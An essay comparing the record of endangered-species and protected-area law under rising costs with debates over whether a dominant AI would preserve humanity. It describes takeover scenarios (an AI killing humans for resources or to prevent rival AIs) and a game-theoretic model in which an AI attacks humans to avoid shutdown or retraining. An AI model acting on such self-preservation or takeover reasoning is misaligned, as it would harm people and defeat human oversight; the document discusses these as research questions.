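# How well species and habitat protections hold when they become expensive, and what this suggests about relying on a dominant agent to keep humanity alive

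## Legal protection of species and places, and the ways cost can undo it

Conservation law is the set of rules governments use to keep particular species and places in existence, and most of it is recent. Qin, Golden Kroner and colleagues (2019), in *Protected area downgrading, downsizing, and degazettement as a threat*, count a handful of protected sites in 1900 and more than 200,000 by the time they wrote, covering about 15 percent of the world's land. Official lists of endangered species came later. The first American list, issued in 1967, had 78 entries, including the grizzly bear and the bald eagle, according to Sheikh, Ward and Crafton (2021), in *The Endangered Species Act*. Li (2026), in *Endangered Species Act*, gives the current total as 2,386, of which 1,680 live in the United States.

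Humans write and can repeal the laws that protect species and places, and the animals and plants have no part in either decision. A party with the power to decide whether another kind of living thing survives is a *dominant agent*. It may spare other kinds for selfish reasons. Gunung Gede National Park in Java, for instance, helps supply Jakarta with fresh water. A dominant agent may also have a *conservation ethic*, a lasting disposition to keep other kinds of living things in existence, partly for their own sake. These motives often mix, so a park's survival is rarely evidence of one alone.

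Some people draw hope from this record that AI might keep humans around, much as humans try to preserve nature. If AI systems become far more powerful than humans, humanity would be in roughly the position wildlife is in now. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who reject this hope, describe it in *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. How reassuring the comparison is depends in part on what people do with their own protections once these become expensive.

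### Protected places

One form of protection applies to an area of land or water. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members include states, government agencies and private organizations, defines a *protected area* as a clearly bounded place set aside and managed, by law or other effective means, for the long-term conservation of nature. Dudley, in *Guidelines for Applying Protected Area Management Categories* (2008), explains that "long-term" means in perpetuity, which excludes temporary fishing closures and farmland left fallow under a short grant. Where conservation conflicts with another use of the place, conservation must take priority.

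Governments own or control the land under most formal protected areas, so the party that grants protection is often the one that would profit from ending it. IUCN's *Guidelines for Protected Areas Legislation* (Lausche, 2011) tries to deal with this through procedure. It recommends that the highest policy-making body, normally the legislature, create a protected area. Only a body of equal or higher rank should be able to shrink or abolish it, after a review at least as thorough as the one that preceded its creation. The grounds should be exceptional, unforeseen when the area was created, and of "compelling and overriding national interest". Most of Lausche's examples are disasters that have already ruined the site. A government that shrinks or abolishes a protected area should set aside new land of equal or greater value for nature.

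National laws follow this advice to varying degrees. Even in a country that adopted all of it, parliament could still pass an act to abolish a park that it had created by an earlier act. Lausche relies on later governments being reluctant to overturn their predecessors' formal decisions and finding it awkward to oppose a public interest openly.

A *rollback* is any legal change that weakens, shrinks or removes a protection. Researchers sort rollbacks of protected areas into three kinds. *Downgrading* loosens the rules on what people may do inside the boundary. *Downsizing* moves the boundary inward. *Degazettement* ends legal protection for the whole area. The three are together called PADDD, and PADDDtracker, a public database of these changes, uses the same terms.

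### Listed species

The other form of protection covers a kind of organism, and the main example here is the US Endangered Species Act of 1973. The Fish and Wildlife Service administers it for land and freshwater species, and the National Marine Fisheries Service for most marine ones. A *listed species* is one that these agencies have placed on the official list as endangered (in danger of extinction in all or a significant portion of its range) or threatened (likely to become endangered in the foreseeable future). Anyone may petition to have a species listed.

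The agencies may not consider cost in that decision, including what a listing would do to nearby building projects. In 1982 Congress added the word "solely" to the Act, so that they must judge a species' status on the scientific and commercial data alone. As Sheikh and colleagues explain, the agencies must weigh economic effects later, when they mark out "critical habitat", the areas a listed species needs, and may weigh them when they suggest changes to a project. Congress also made one exception for human interests at the outset, by barring the listing of certain insects that the government judges to be pests.

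Listing a species creates two main duties. The first applies to everyone and forbids the *take* of an endangered animal, which includes killing, capturing, harassing or harming it. The agencies' regulations defined harm to include habitat damage that actually kills or injures wildlife, and the Supreme Court upheld that definition in 1995. The definition made the ban much more expensive, because a timber company could break the law by felling trees if the loss of habitat killed or injured owls.

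The second duty falls on federal agencies. An agency that plans to carry out, fund or permit a project that may affect a listed species must go through a review called *consultation*, under section 7 of the Act. If harm looks likely, the wildlife agency writes a formal opinion. If it finds *jeopardy*, meaning that the project is likely to threaten the species' continued existence, it must look for a feasible alternative that serves the project's purpose and avoids the danger. If no alternative exists, or the agency behind the project will not accept one, the Endangered Species Committee, a panel of senior officials nicknamed the "God Squad", can grant an *exemption* that lets the project proceed despite the Act.

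The agencies can also take a species off the list through the same rule-making process that put it there, and Congress can amend the Act. Removal can mean success, because the Act defines conservation as bringing a species to the point where it no longer needs the Act. Li gives the brown pelican as an example of a species that recovered, in 1985. A count of withdrawn protections therefore means little without the reason each one ended.

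### What a protection costs, and whom

*Costs in conservation* (Adams, 2024) distinguishes the cost of acquiring land and the ongoing cost of managing it from the *opportunity cost*, which is the income or other benefit that people give up because they are not allowed to use the land, water or species. Opportunity cost is the most dangerous of these because it can change while the protection stays the same.

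Suppose a government sets aside a forest in a remote valley. The timber would sell for $2 million a year, but hauling it over the hills would cost nearly that much, so the country gives up perhaps $100,000 a year by leaving the trees alone. Then the transport ministry builds a road through the next valley, which makes hauling cheaper, and logging would now make a profit of $1.5 million a year. Ten years later, geologists find copper under the ridge, and a mine would make a profit of $60 million a year. The forest is still untouched and the law is the same, but the opportunity cost of protecting it has risen six-hundredfold.

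That $60 million is the absolute cost. Its share of wealth depends on how rich the country is. If the country's income is $20 billion a year, the forest costs it 0.3 percent of that. If the country becomes three times as rich while the price of copper stays the same, the share falls to 0.1 percent. The absolute cost can even rise while the share falls, if the mine gains value but the country's wealth grows faster.

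Opposition also depends on how many people bear the cost. A cost of $60 million spread over 5 million citizens is $12 each, which few would notice. If it falls on 2,000 valley households that hold the mineral rights, it is $30,000 each, which gives them a strong reason to fight the reserve. A loss can also spread from a few people to many, as when a shortage of water or electricity reaches a whole region, and the opponents may then be a majority.

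Real protections show the same divergence, since a sum that is small for humanity as a whole can be a large share of income for people living beside a protected forest. In *Who bears the cost of forest conservation?*, Poudyal, Jones and colleagues (2018) studied 453 households around a belt of protected rainforest in eastern Madagascar, where the rules forbid clearing forest for farming. They asked each household to choose between packages that combined different amounts of aid with different degrees of freedom to clear land, and used the choices to estimate the cost of the ban. The median loss had a present value of $2,375 per household. Converted to a yearly figure, that was between 27 and 84 percent of annual income for a household in the middle of the range, depending on the discount rate, and a larger share for poorer ones. These estimates come from stated choices, not observed losses,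 though the team had tested the method in the area beforehand. More than half of the households entitled to compensation had received none. Full compensation would take about ten times what the project had spent, which Poudyal and colleagues still think affordable given the forest's value to the world.

Planners have some choice about where the burden lands. Adams describes three designs for enlarging a forest reserve in Paraguay, the Mbaracayu Forest Biosphere Reserve:

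| Aim of the design | Smallholders lose | Others lose |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total cost, about $3 million | $1.2 million | Ranchers $1.5 million |
| Spare the smallholders, total $5.7 million | $0.3 million | Soybean producers $1.3 million |
| Spare the soybean producers | $3.7 million, together with ranchers | Soybean producers $0.05 million |

The cheapest design puts close to half of its cost on subsistence farmers. On a national scale, *The Conservation Business*, a 2004 feature in *PLoS Biology*, gives an estimate that Kenya's parks and reserves would be worth around $270 million a year to Kenyans if they developed the land. It also quotes the conservation biologist Andrew Balmford, who says that local people usually bear the costs while the benefits are spread widely.

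### Five ways a protection can fail

Rising cost can defeat a protection by five routes, and most of them leave the statute in place.

The plainest way for cost to undo legal protection is for a government to withdraw it openly, so that anyone who reads the official record can see what happened and who did it. In 2010 the governor of the Brazilian state of Rondônia abolished ten conservation areas and weakened or shrank four more, which cleared the way for the Jirau hydroelectric dam.

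An exemption is nearly as visible but narrower, because the general rule still applies to everything except one project or class of projects. In the latest American case, the Endangered Species Committee exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico (which the US government now calls the Gulf of America) in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Endangered Species Committee (“God Squad”) Exemption of Oil and Gas Activities* (2026).

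Officials can also interpret the law more narrowly without changing its text. If "harm" no longer includes damage to habitat, the ban on take covers less, without any vote in Congress. Courts sometimes reverse such changes. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, which tracks the litigation, reports that in March 2026 a federal judge struck down four regulations on consultation and critical habitat, more than six years after they were issued in 2019, because they contradicted the Act and wrongly narrowed it.

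Protection can fail for lack of money or enforcement without anyone deciding against the species. The standing authorization of funds for the Endangered Species Act expired in October 1992, and Congress has since funded the Act through annual appropriations. In Madagascar, the ban on clearing forest is weakly enforced even in some long-established protected areas. More generally, Dudley notes that many protected areas are not yet fully implemented or managed.

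The last route is delay. Under the Act, the agencies can find that a species deserves listing but that more urgent cases come first. The species then becomes a "candidate", with no statutory protection, and the agencies reconsider it every year. They have twelve months to rule on a petition but have often missed that deadline; a lawsuit in February 2020 alleged that they had missed it for 231 species. Some of the delay is due to cost, since a small staff can study only a limited number of species each year. If only a few dozen individuals remain when a species is listed, it may still die out despite full legal protection.

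A species can recover before the law protects its habitat and decline while that protection is in force, as the Arabian oryx, a white desert antelope, did in Oman. It had been extinct in the wild for about a decade when conservationists released animals there in 1982. The herd grew for twelve years before the government created the Arabian Oryx Sanctuary around it in 1994. Soon afterwards poachers cut the population severely, while the sanctuary legally still covered its full 34,000 square kilometers. Oman did not reduce the sanctuary until 2007, when it cut the area by 90 percent, citing the poaching. The land it released overlapped with oil and gas concessions. Anyone relying on legal records alone would have dated the oryx's trouble to 2007, about ten years too late. Qin and colleagues find the effect of the reduction on the oryx hard to judge, because poaching had already depleted the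 herd.

### The inference from wildlife to humanity

The hope that Yudkowsky and Soares describe can be set out in steps:

1. Humans dominate other species, in the sense that human choices decide whether many of them survive.
2. Humans nevertheless preserve many of those species, at some cost to themselves and partly out of a conservation ethic.
3. An AI far more powerful than humanity might have a similar ethic.
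4. So such an AI might keep humanity alive.

The conclusion concerns survival only. It promises nothing about how people would live, or how many of them.

Much of the dispute over AI is about step 3. The history of parks and endangered species cannot settle that dispute, because it concerns a dominant agent, humanity, that already has a conservation ethic to some degree. It does bear on the move from step 3 to step 4. An agent may sincerely want another species to survive and still give way when protecting it means giving up a mine, a dam or an oil field. Humans have faced such choices many times, so their record can test how well a conservation ethic holds as protection becomes more expensive.

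## Three answers to whether a conservation ethic can be relied on

People have given three main answers to whether a dominant agent's conservation ethic would keep humanity alive. The first is that such an ethic is too weak and too selective to rely on. The second is that even a very weak ethic would be enough, because a powerful agent could preserve humanity while giving up almost nothing. The third is that the ethic deserves little trust, and that humanity should rely instead on law, trade and the balance of power among many agents. Much of the debate took place in blog posts and their comments, where participants often answered one another directly.

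### An ethic mixed with other motives

Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mainly object that an advanced AI would end up with strange desires and no conservation ethic. On the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they also suppose, for the sake of argument, that it would have one, and ask how much good that would do humanity.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite human behavior as evidence, writing that preservation often loses when people have to choose between preserving nature and some other goal. The Jirau dam in Brazil would be a fair example. But they do not base their argument on such losses, which they concede may only reflect limited technology. A country with a cheaper source of electricity has no reason to flood a valley, so with better technology people might have both the power and the forest.

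This concession limits how much the history of conservation can support their side. A long list of abandoned parks would show that the human conservation ethic fails at the costs people have actually faced, but it would be weak evidence about what happens when the costs are a million times lower.

They put more weight on how selectively people preserve species. Campaigners rally to save the panda, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog stay obscure until they die out. Many people would gladly exterminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills about half a million children a year. On this view, hardly anyone wants to preserve species purely for the sake of it. People want to keep the ones they find beautiful, interesting or otherwise valuable, and that depends on all their other values. An AI's conservation ethic would depend just as much on its other values, and nobody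 knows what those would be or whether they would lead it to preserve humanity.

The earwig and the frog, however, are examples of neglect. Yudkowsky and Soares do not suggest that anyone promised to save them and backed out when the cost rose. A law can also protect species that the public supporting it cares little about. An ugly mussel is as eligible for listing under the Endangered Species Act as an eagle, though the Act's exception for insect pests is roughly what one would expect from the mosquito example.

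A preserver may also change what it keeps. Jewel wasps, botflies and screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat their way out. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people with unlimited technology would leave these insects exactly as they are. People might engineer the insects to numb the host or lay their eggs in plants. An AI might feel about some human states of mind as people feel about the screwworm, and breed humans without loneliness or without music. By its own standards it would have preserved humanity, though few people alive today might agree.

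Better technology does not reduce this danger, because a more capable agent can alter more. The history of conservation offers only weak evidence about it, since people have rarely been able to redesign a wild species. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people would flourish under an AI only if it cared specifically about human flourishing, which is a narrower target than a general preference for preservation.

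### Preservation that costs almost nothing

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, attributes recent extinctions mainly to limited technology. If that is right, an agent with far better technology might seldom have a reason to let another species die out. Nesov writes that the species now under pressure are the ones that are costly to preserve. People may not know how their activities affect a species, may fail to coordinate its protection, or may have to put up with the damage it does. A sufficiently advanced AI could deal with all three problems using trivial resources.

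This answer compares two shares of everything a dominant agent has. Let *v* be the largest share it would give up to save a weaker kind, and *c* the share that saving it would take. The rule is that the weaker kind survives if *v* > *c*.

For a typical household beside the protected rainforest in Madagascar, *c* is a large part of a year's income, and few people have an ethic strong enough to make them give up that much. If *c* were one part in a billion, an agent that cared enough to give up two parts in a billion would accept it. But if *v* is zero, the agent would not accept even the smallest *c*.

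Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the work of getting AI systems to want what people intend), made the best-known case for this answer in a comment under Soares's *But why would the AI kill us* (2023). Soares's post argues that an AI wholly indifferent to people would kill them. It could burn the biosphere for fuel, or enclose the Sun to collect its energy, which would freeze the Earth. People who had built one superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might also build another, and the first would want to prevent that. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply once cars arrived. The remaining horses survive because some people enjoy having them around.

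Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion of its resources. The largest part of that is avoiding delay, since keeping the Earth livable while it built up its industry might set the AI back about a month. For a very powerful AI, the energy in the biosphere and the resources needed to guard against human resistance would both be negligible. Another commenter added that several AI guards for every living person would use little energy compared with what the people use.

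With so little at stake, even a faint preference for or against human survival would decide the matter, and Christiano thinks faint preferences are common. One trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most human societies would spend far more on preserving the environment, helping aliens, or honoring gods they are fairly sure do not exist. An AI's preferences would probably form as messily as human ones did, so Christiano sees no good reason to be confident that it would care nothing for the civilization that built it.

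Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people closer to 50 percent than to 99 percent. The reasons a takeover might do so fit the rule above. If powerful AI systems are at war with each other, delaying a few days to spare people could lose the war. A weaker AI in the middle of a takeover might be unable to make humans harmless without killing them. Or an AI might want something that human survival gets in the way of, such as turning the whole Earth into a data center. An agent that has already won gives up little by preserving people, but it may have to give up much more while it is still taking over.

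Soares replied that the post was only about complete indifference, and admitted to not thinking much about the rest. Soares also conceded that an AI might well care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but does not count a modified copy as survival. People who decided to preserve the environment might tune it to their own taste or remove the suffering of wild animals. An AI that treated humanity the same way would preserve only a facsimile. Soares also expects a single system to gain a decisive lead quickly, so that any war between AIs would be short. If that is right, it weakens Christiano's leading reason for expecting mass death.

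The point about copies changes the rule, because the agent also compares humans with whatever else might satisfy the same wish. Suppose it would give up five billionths of its resources for the existing human race, and keeping it takes one billionth. The agent gains four billionths by keeping people, so the condition holds. But suppose a redesigned humanity is worth eight billionths to it and takes the same amount to keep. The agent would gain seven billionths by replacing the people now alive, so it would replace them. Reducing the resources needed wouldn't protect them, because both options already take very little.

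### The price of sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a structure that captures all of its light. The light the AI would lose by leaving a gap for the Earth is one part of what it would give up to spare humanity, and that part is easy to calculate.

Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions. By the time it reaches the Earth's distance, *d*, which is about 1.5 × 10¹¹ meters, it covers a sphere with an area of 4π*d*². The Earth's radius, *r*, is about 6.4 × 10⁶ meters, so it blocks a disc with an area of π*r*². The share it intercepts is

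π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. The same share of humanity's resources, on Christiano's scale, would be roughly $45,000 a year.

This falls near the upper end of Christiano's range. An agent willing to give up a billionth of its income would leave the gap, but one willing to give up only a trillionth would not, because the gap takes about 450 times that much. It might still look for a way to keep people alive that uses less energy. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everyone, which is only about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. But that would power only human bodies, without forests, oceans or fields. The less an agent is willing to give up, the less the humanity it preserves may resemble the present one.

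Yudkowsky does not think humanity is safe just because sparing it would take so little. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had a fortune of about $170 billion, and the same tiny share of it comes to $77. If a stranger asks Arnault for $77, Yudkowsky writes, the answer is no. He uses the analogy to argue against a claim popular among enthusiasts for rapid AI development, that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone simply because the solar system is so large. Whether Arnault gives away $77 depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on how rich he is.

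Several readers thought the example undermined the argument it was meant to support. Arnault has given at least tens of millions of dollars to charity, and one commenter put the total at around $100 million, a little under a thousandth of his fortune. A prediction that so rich a man would spare something for the less fortunate would therefore have been correct, but the commenter who first raised this point added that it implies nothing about superintelligences.

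Another reader pointed out that Arnault has to refuse because so many people could ask. Giving $77 to each of 8 billion people would cost more than three times what he owns. But there is only one Earth, and the same reader thought Arnault would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. A third commenter thought humanity's request would be easier to grant than a request for cash, because humanity would be asking to keep something it already has.

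One commenter on Yudkowsky's side distinguished caring a little from caring enough. Suppose an AI would pay $1 for a person's survival. Today that might seem plenty, because air and a habitable planet are free. In an economy that was taking the Earth apart, oxygen, food and a safe place to live would all be expensive manufactured goods, and $1 would not buy them. This is the most useful of the replies because it shows that *c* depends on what the AI is doing with everything around the people it might save, not just on the size of the Sun.

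Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less than the tone of their debate suggests. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that does not value humanity at all would have no reason to spare it, even if doing so took few resources, and Christiano never denied this. Christiano argues that the AI may well care about humanity slightly, which Arnault's habits can neither confirm nor refute. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'*, a post written shortly afterwards, describes the question as unresolved.

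Nesov suggests that an AI could acquire a little concern for humanity from its training. Language models learn from human writing, and companies then try, with partial success, to give them acceptable values. The resulting AI might regard humanity much as people would regard a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not let the octopuses die out if saving them took trivial resources and carried no risk. The AI would also have no motive to mistreat the people it kept. Farm animals suffer because people profit from them, but Nesov expects a mature superintelligence to have no use for humans.

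Nesov predicts that humanity will survive with a sliver of the universe's resources and permanently lose control over the rest. One reader called even this a fragile balance, since humanity would die out if the AI valued it slightly less than other uses of those resources. Nesov accepts that his prediction requires the AI to have some minimal concern for humanity. He also allows that a stingy superintelligence could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, much as a seed bank might stand in for a forest. "The weaker kind survives" could therefore be true even if everyone now alive died.

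### Rules that bind agents who do not care

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had argued years earlier that people worry too much about the values of future machines. *Prefer Law to Values* (Hanson, 2009) compares the situation to choosing a country to retire to. A sensible retiree looks for low prices, pleasant company and safety from theft and violence, and does not study surveys of what the inhabitants believe. Retirees have few skills to sell, but with savings they can live well among far more productive people as long as the country protects property.

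In Hanson's argument, humans would be the pensioners in a world of vastly more capable robots. His main condition is that the same laws govern robots' dealings with one another and with humans, presumably because robots would hesitate to abolish laws that protect their own property from other robots.

Hanson uses wild animals as an example of the opposite situation. He argues that they do not obey laws, keep the peace or make good trading partners, so people pay them "lip service" without really liking them much. One reader objected that each generation of Americans since Theodore Roosevelt's time has supported greater protection for wildlife, and a law that can stop a timber company from felling trees does seem like more than lip service. But Hanson's argument only requires that the law protect such creatures less than it protects those who obey it in return. On this view, the lesson of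 conservation is that humanity should make sure it is part of that mutual arrangement.

In a later post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson considers how people keep the peace with strangers. He argues that trade, contracts, law and treaties depend much less on empathy than on commitments and each side's ability to monitor the other. He recommends that humans and machines live among each other, so that many alliances include both, and that the same institutions treat them as similarly as possible.

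Katja Grace's *Might law save us from uncaring AI* describes how strong agents might have reason to obey laws that protect the weak, even if no one cares about the weak. Grace treats law as a standing commitment by a very large group to side with the victim whenever some members try to dominate others. Anyone who wants to rob a weak minority must then win over a majority, measured by power, without being reported. Each person they approach has a reason to expose the plot, because joining it risks punishment. A successful robbery would also give everyone more reason to expect another, and many of the robbers could be among the next victims.

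Grace grants that compassion and conformity may also hold human societies together, which makes it hard to see how law would work without them. A better test would be how well law protects groups that most people would not mind robbing, such as criminals or hated minorities. Grace suspects that law protects them considerably, but had not studied the question in depth.

Grace's mechanism has two weak points. An agent stronger than everyone else combined need not fear enforcement by the majority. A sharp line between two groups also makes it easier for one to turn on the other, because each attacker can guess without coordinating that the rest of the group will join in, and those on the winning side can see the attack as a special case that doesn't threaten them. Grace therefore thinks humans would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures than facing a single separate class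 of machines.

Wildlife is in the worst position on both counts. Humans together can overpower every other species, and the line between humans and other animals is about as sharp as any such line. Legal protection for animals depends on some humans being willing to restrain others, as when a judge rules against an agency or a conservation group sues a developer. Humanity under AI might likewise depend on some AI systems restraining others. One commenter on Soares's post doubted that they would, because the colonial powers fought one another constantly and still subdued the peoples they colonized.

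### Why trade might succeed where a promise fails

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, make the case for law with a mathematical model. They study an earlier period than Nesov does, when AIs are powerful enough to threaten humanity but do not yet dominate it. The companies that own the AIs can shut them down or retrain them, and an AI with its own goals has reason to prevent this. In the model, each side can either attack, by trying to permanently disable the other, or leave the other alone. Higher numbers are better for the side that gets them.

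| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000; humans 1,000 | AI 5,000; humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0; humans 5,000 | AI 3,000; humans 3,000 |

If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by keeping the peace. If the humans keep the peace, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by keeping the peace. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for the humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, though both could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The exact numbers don't matter as long as their order stays the same, but that order is an assumption, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other models of the conflict are possible.

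Humans could try to avoid a fight by promising AIs protection, such as a right not to be needlessly deleted or reprogrammed. An earlier abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety* compares this to the right against needless harm that humans have granted some animals, and predicts that it would have little effect. In the model, humans may still make a protected AI work for human ends. If the AI submits, it gets 1,500 and the humans get 3,500, while a fight still leaves each with 1,000. The AI therefore does better by submitting, but only by 500. It would go back to attacking if the protection were worth so much less to it that submitting left it with under 1,000.

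The promise also lacks credibility because it benefits one side only by making the other worse off, so the losing side always has a reason to break it. *Beyond Control*, a summary of the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why humans would not "discard a costly promise" under pressure. The same question applies to a listed species. Protecting an owl's habitat causes a loss to the timber's owner, and the owl cannot compensate them.

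Salib and Goldstein propose instead giving AIs the private rights that corporations already have to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongful harm. Humans could then, for instance, trade computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each party would give up something it values less than what it gets. An attack would end all future deals, so each profitable deal the two sides expect to make gives them another reason to keep the peace. A single contract in which both sides promise not to destroy each other would not work, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it.

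Suppose, using invented figures, that trade adds 100 a year to each side's payoff for 30 years. Lasting peace is then worth 6,000 to each side, the original 3,000 plus 3,000 from trade, compared with 5,000 for a surprise attack. A side that expects peace therefore has no reason to break it, but a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking. Trade makes peace stable once both sides expect it, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

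This helps humanity under a dominant AI only if people still have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might have it for a long time because of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An AI's time could become so valuable that the AI would gain by leaving less valuable tasks to people.

Yudkowsky accepts the principle and gives an example. Freedonia and Sylvania each need 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make them, and Sylvania, which is slower at both, needs 50. If Freedonia bakes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia's work falls to 25 hours and Sylvania's to 45.

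The arithmetic applies only if both countries continue to exist. Freedonia saves one hour by trading, but if it could save ten by seizing Sylvania's land, the principle gives it no reason not to. Yudkowsky cites the European conquest of the Americas, where the inhabitants' labor was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than taking their land. He also cites horses, whose work may not earn their owner enough to pay for their hay.

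Hanson had already conceded that most horses could not earn a subsistence wage after the car arrived. In his posts, he argues that people, unlike horses, can own things, so modest savings and secure property rights could support their descendants even if nobody wanted to hire them. This argument depends entirely on property rights rather than on the value of human labor. Those rights would be most secure among many AIs that needed the same rules to restrain each other. A single AI that could defeat all the rest would have much less reason to respect anyone's property.

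### The questions that divide them

Part of this disagreement is about minds that nobody has built. The rest is about facts, and the conservation record provides evidence on several of them.

1. **How often do governments withdraw protection, and is cost the reason?** Frequent withdrawals for the sake of dams, mines and farms would support the view that the ethic gives way to other goals. After Yudkowsky and Soares's concession about technology, they would support it only for costs of the size that humans face.

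2. **Does strict law resist where goodwill alone would not?** Hanson's remark about lip service suggests that wildlife can expect little from the law, because it is no party to the bargain. If the Endangered Species Act has stopped expensive projects that powerful people wanted, law can sometimes protect creatures that have nothing to trade, at least when some humans can go to court for them.

3. **Do protected species survive?** The Arabian oryx of Oman declined inside a sanctuary whose boundaries had not yet changed. If that is common, a count of laws still in force exaggerates how well the ethic works.

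4. **Is a low cost enough?** Christiano and Nesov's answer implies that species which people could save for very little should seldom die out once people know about the danger. Many such extinctions would suggest that people often place no value on a species, or that a slight concern spread over billions of people often leads to no action.

5. **What carries over to AI?** Humans can speak, own property and threaten reprisals, which no panda can do. An AI, for its part, may lack whatever leads people to care about pandas. Even a complete history of human conservation would leave both differences to be weighed on other evidence.

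## How often protected areas lose protection, and why

Governments have rolled back protected areas thousands of times since the 1890s, usually so that people could build on the land, mine it or live off it. Only a small share of the total protected area has lost protection entirely. It is harder to show that governments rolled back protections because they had become too expensive, since most of the evidence is lists of legal changes, with little about what each place would have earned without protection.

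### The global count

For *The uncertain future of protected lands and waters* (2019), Golden Kroner, Qin and colleagues searched legal archives and consulted experts to find rollbacks in the United States and the nine countries of Amazonia. They added existing records from 66 other countries, some from equally systematic searches and others from chance finds or volunteers' reports. They counted one legal change to one protected area as one event.

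| | World, 1892–2018 | United States, 1892–2017 | Amazonian countries, 1961–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 3,749 | 269 | 440 |
| Area removed from protection (km²) | 519,857 | 15,555 | 154,857 |
| Area under looser rules (km²) | 1,659,972 | 511,307 | 209,004 |
| Share tied to industrial use | 62% of events with a known cause | 13% | 83% |
| Share later reversed | 24% | not given | 67% |

Most of the events worldwide, 2,705 of them, were downgradings, which only loosen the rules. Governments also enacted 698 downsizings and 346 degazettements.

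Over 126 years, governments removed protection from an area equal to about 2.6 percent of the roughly 20 million square kilometers of land they protect today. They loosened the rules across an area three times as large. *The hidden abandonment crisis affecting global conservation*, a University of Kent press release from November 2025, says that nearly 3,800 legal reversals stripped protection from an area the size of Greenland, which is right only if the places with loosened rules are included.

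The record looks worse when measured by the number of reserves instead of their area. The events affected 3,048 protected areas, about 1.5 percent of the roughly 200,000 worldwide, but the true share is probably much higher because in many countries nobody has searched the archives. Where researchers did search, rollbacks had affected 12 percent of state-designated areas in Amazonia, 20 percent of land reserves in Australia and 43 percent in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

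Most of the recorded events are recent. Of the 3,710 with a known date, 2,898 (78 percent) took place between 2000 and 2018, and 2,398 (about 65 percent) from 2008 on. The published article swaps these two counts. Rollbacks may be accelerating, but governments also had far more reserves to roll back by 2010 than in 1950, and a decree from 1925 is much harder to find than one from 2015. Measuring how much of the rise in recorded events is real would require a yearly rate per reserve, based on equally good records for every decade.

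PADDDtracker's newer total is more than 4,400 events in 74 countries up to 2020. The proportions hardly change, with 77 percent of events dating from 2000 or later and 61 percent serving industrial extraction or development.

### One decision, many events

The US total depends heavily on how events are counted. Of the 269 events, 186 came from a single 2016 regulation, in which the National Park Service provisionally allowed Native American tribes to gather plants in its parks for traditional purposes, as long as this had no significant ecological impact. Each affected park was counted as a separate downgrading. Those 186 events are not evidence that Americans abandon nature when protecting it gets expensive.

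Only 34 of the American events served industrial-scale extraction or development. Some were serious. Congress cut Yosemite National Park by 30 percent in 1905 to allow forestry and mining, and the government shrank Joshua Tree for mining in 1950. But the 34 also include eight national forests where the government allowed ski infrastructure in 1986.

Worldwide, 89 percent of rollbacks came from legal acts that covered several protected areas at once. The other 400 or so each came from a decision about one place. Rollbacks have affected 85 percent of protected areas in Colombia and 43 percent in Peru, because reforms of national law opened many of them together to mining, farming or infrastructure. A legislature that passes such a reform has probably not weighed the minerals under each park against the animals living there. It has decided that parks in general should give way. That is arguably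 worse news for anyone relying on a conservation ethic, but it is a single failure even if it affects fifty parks.

Golden Kroner and colleagues could identify a cause for 3,015 of the events, and 1,884 of those, or 62 percent, were industrial. The share among all events could be anywhere from 50 percent, if none of the unexplained events were industrial, to 70 percent, if all of them were. Infrastructure makes up about seven in ten of the industrial events, far more than mining, commercial farming, or oil and gas.

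Another 852 events, or 28 percent of those with a known cause, settled local claims or relieved local pressure on land, for example by letting villagers stay or letting people gather food. Protection had opportunity costs in these cases too. For households like those beside Madagascar's rainforest, a ban on clearing land can take a larger share of income than forgoing a dam takes from a whole country. Altogether, about nine in ten rollbacks with a known cause let people use a place in a way the old rules had prevented. Fewer than 2 percent of events had to do with conservation planning, such as giving up a poor site for a better one.

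Governments later reversed 24 percent of the rollbacks worldwide and 67 percent of those in Amazonia, by revoking the looser rules or creating new protected areas. Amazonia accounts for about a third of all known reversals, many of which involved the sweeping reforms in Colombia and Peru. A reversal helps a forest that loggers have not reached yet. Once the trees are gone, it may restore only the forest's legal status, and it cannot help a species that is already extinct.

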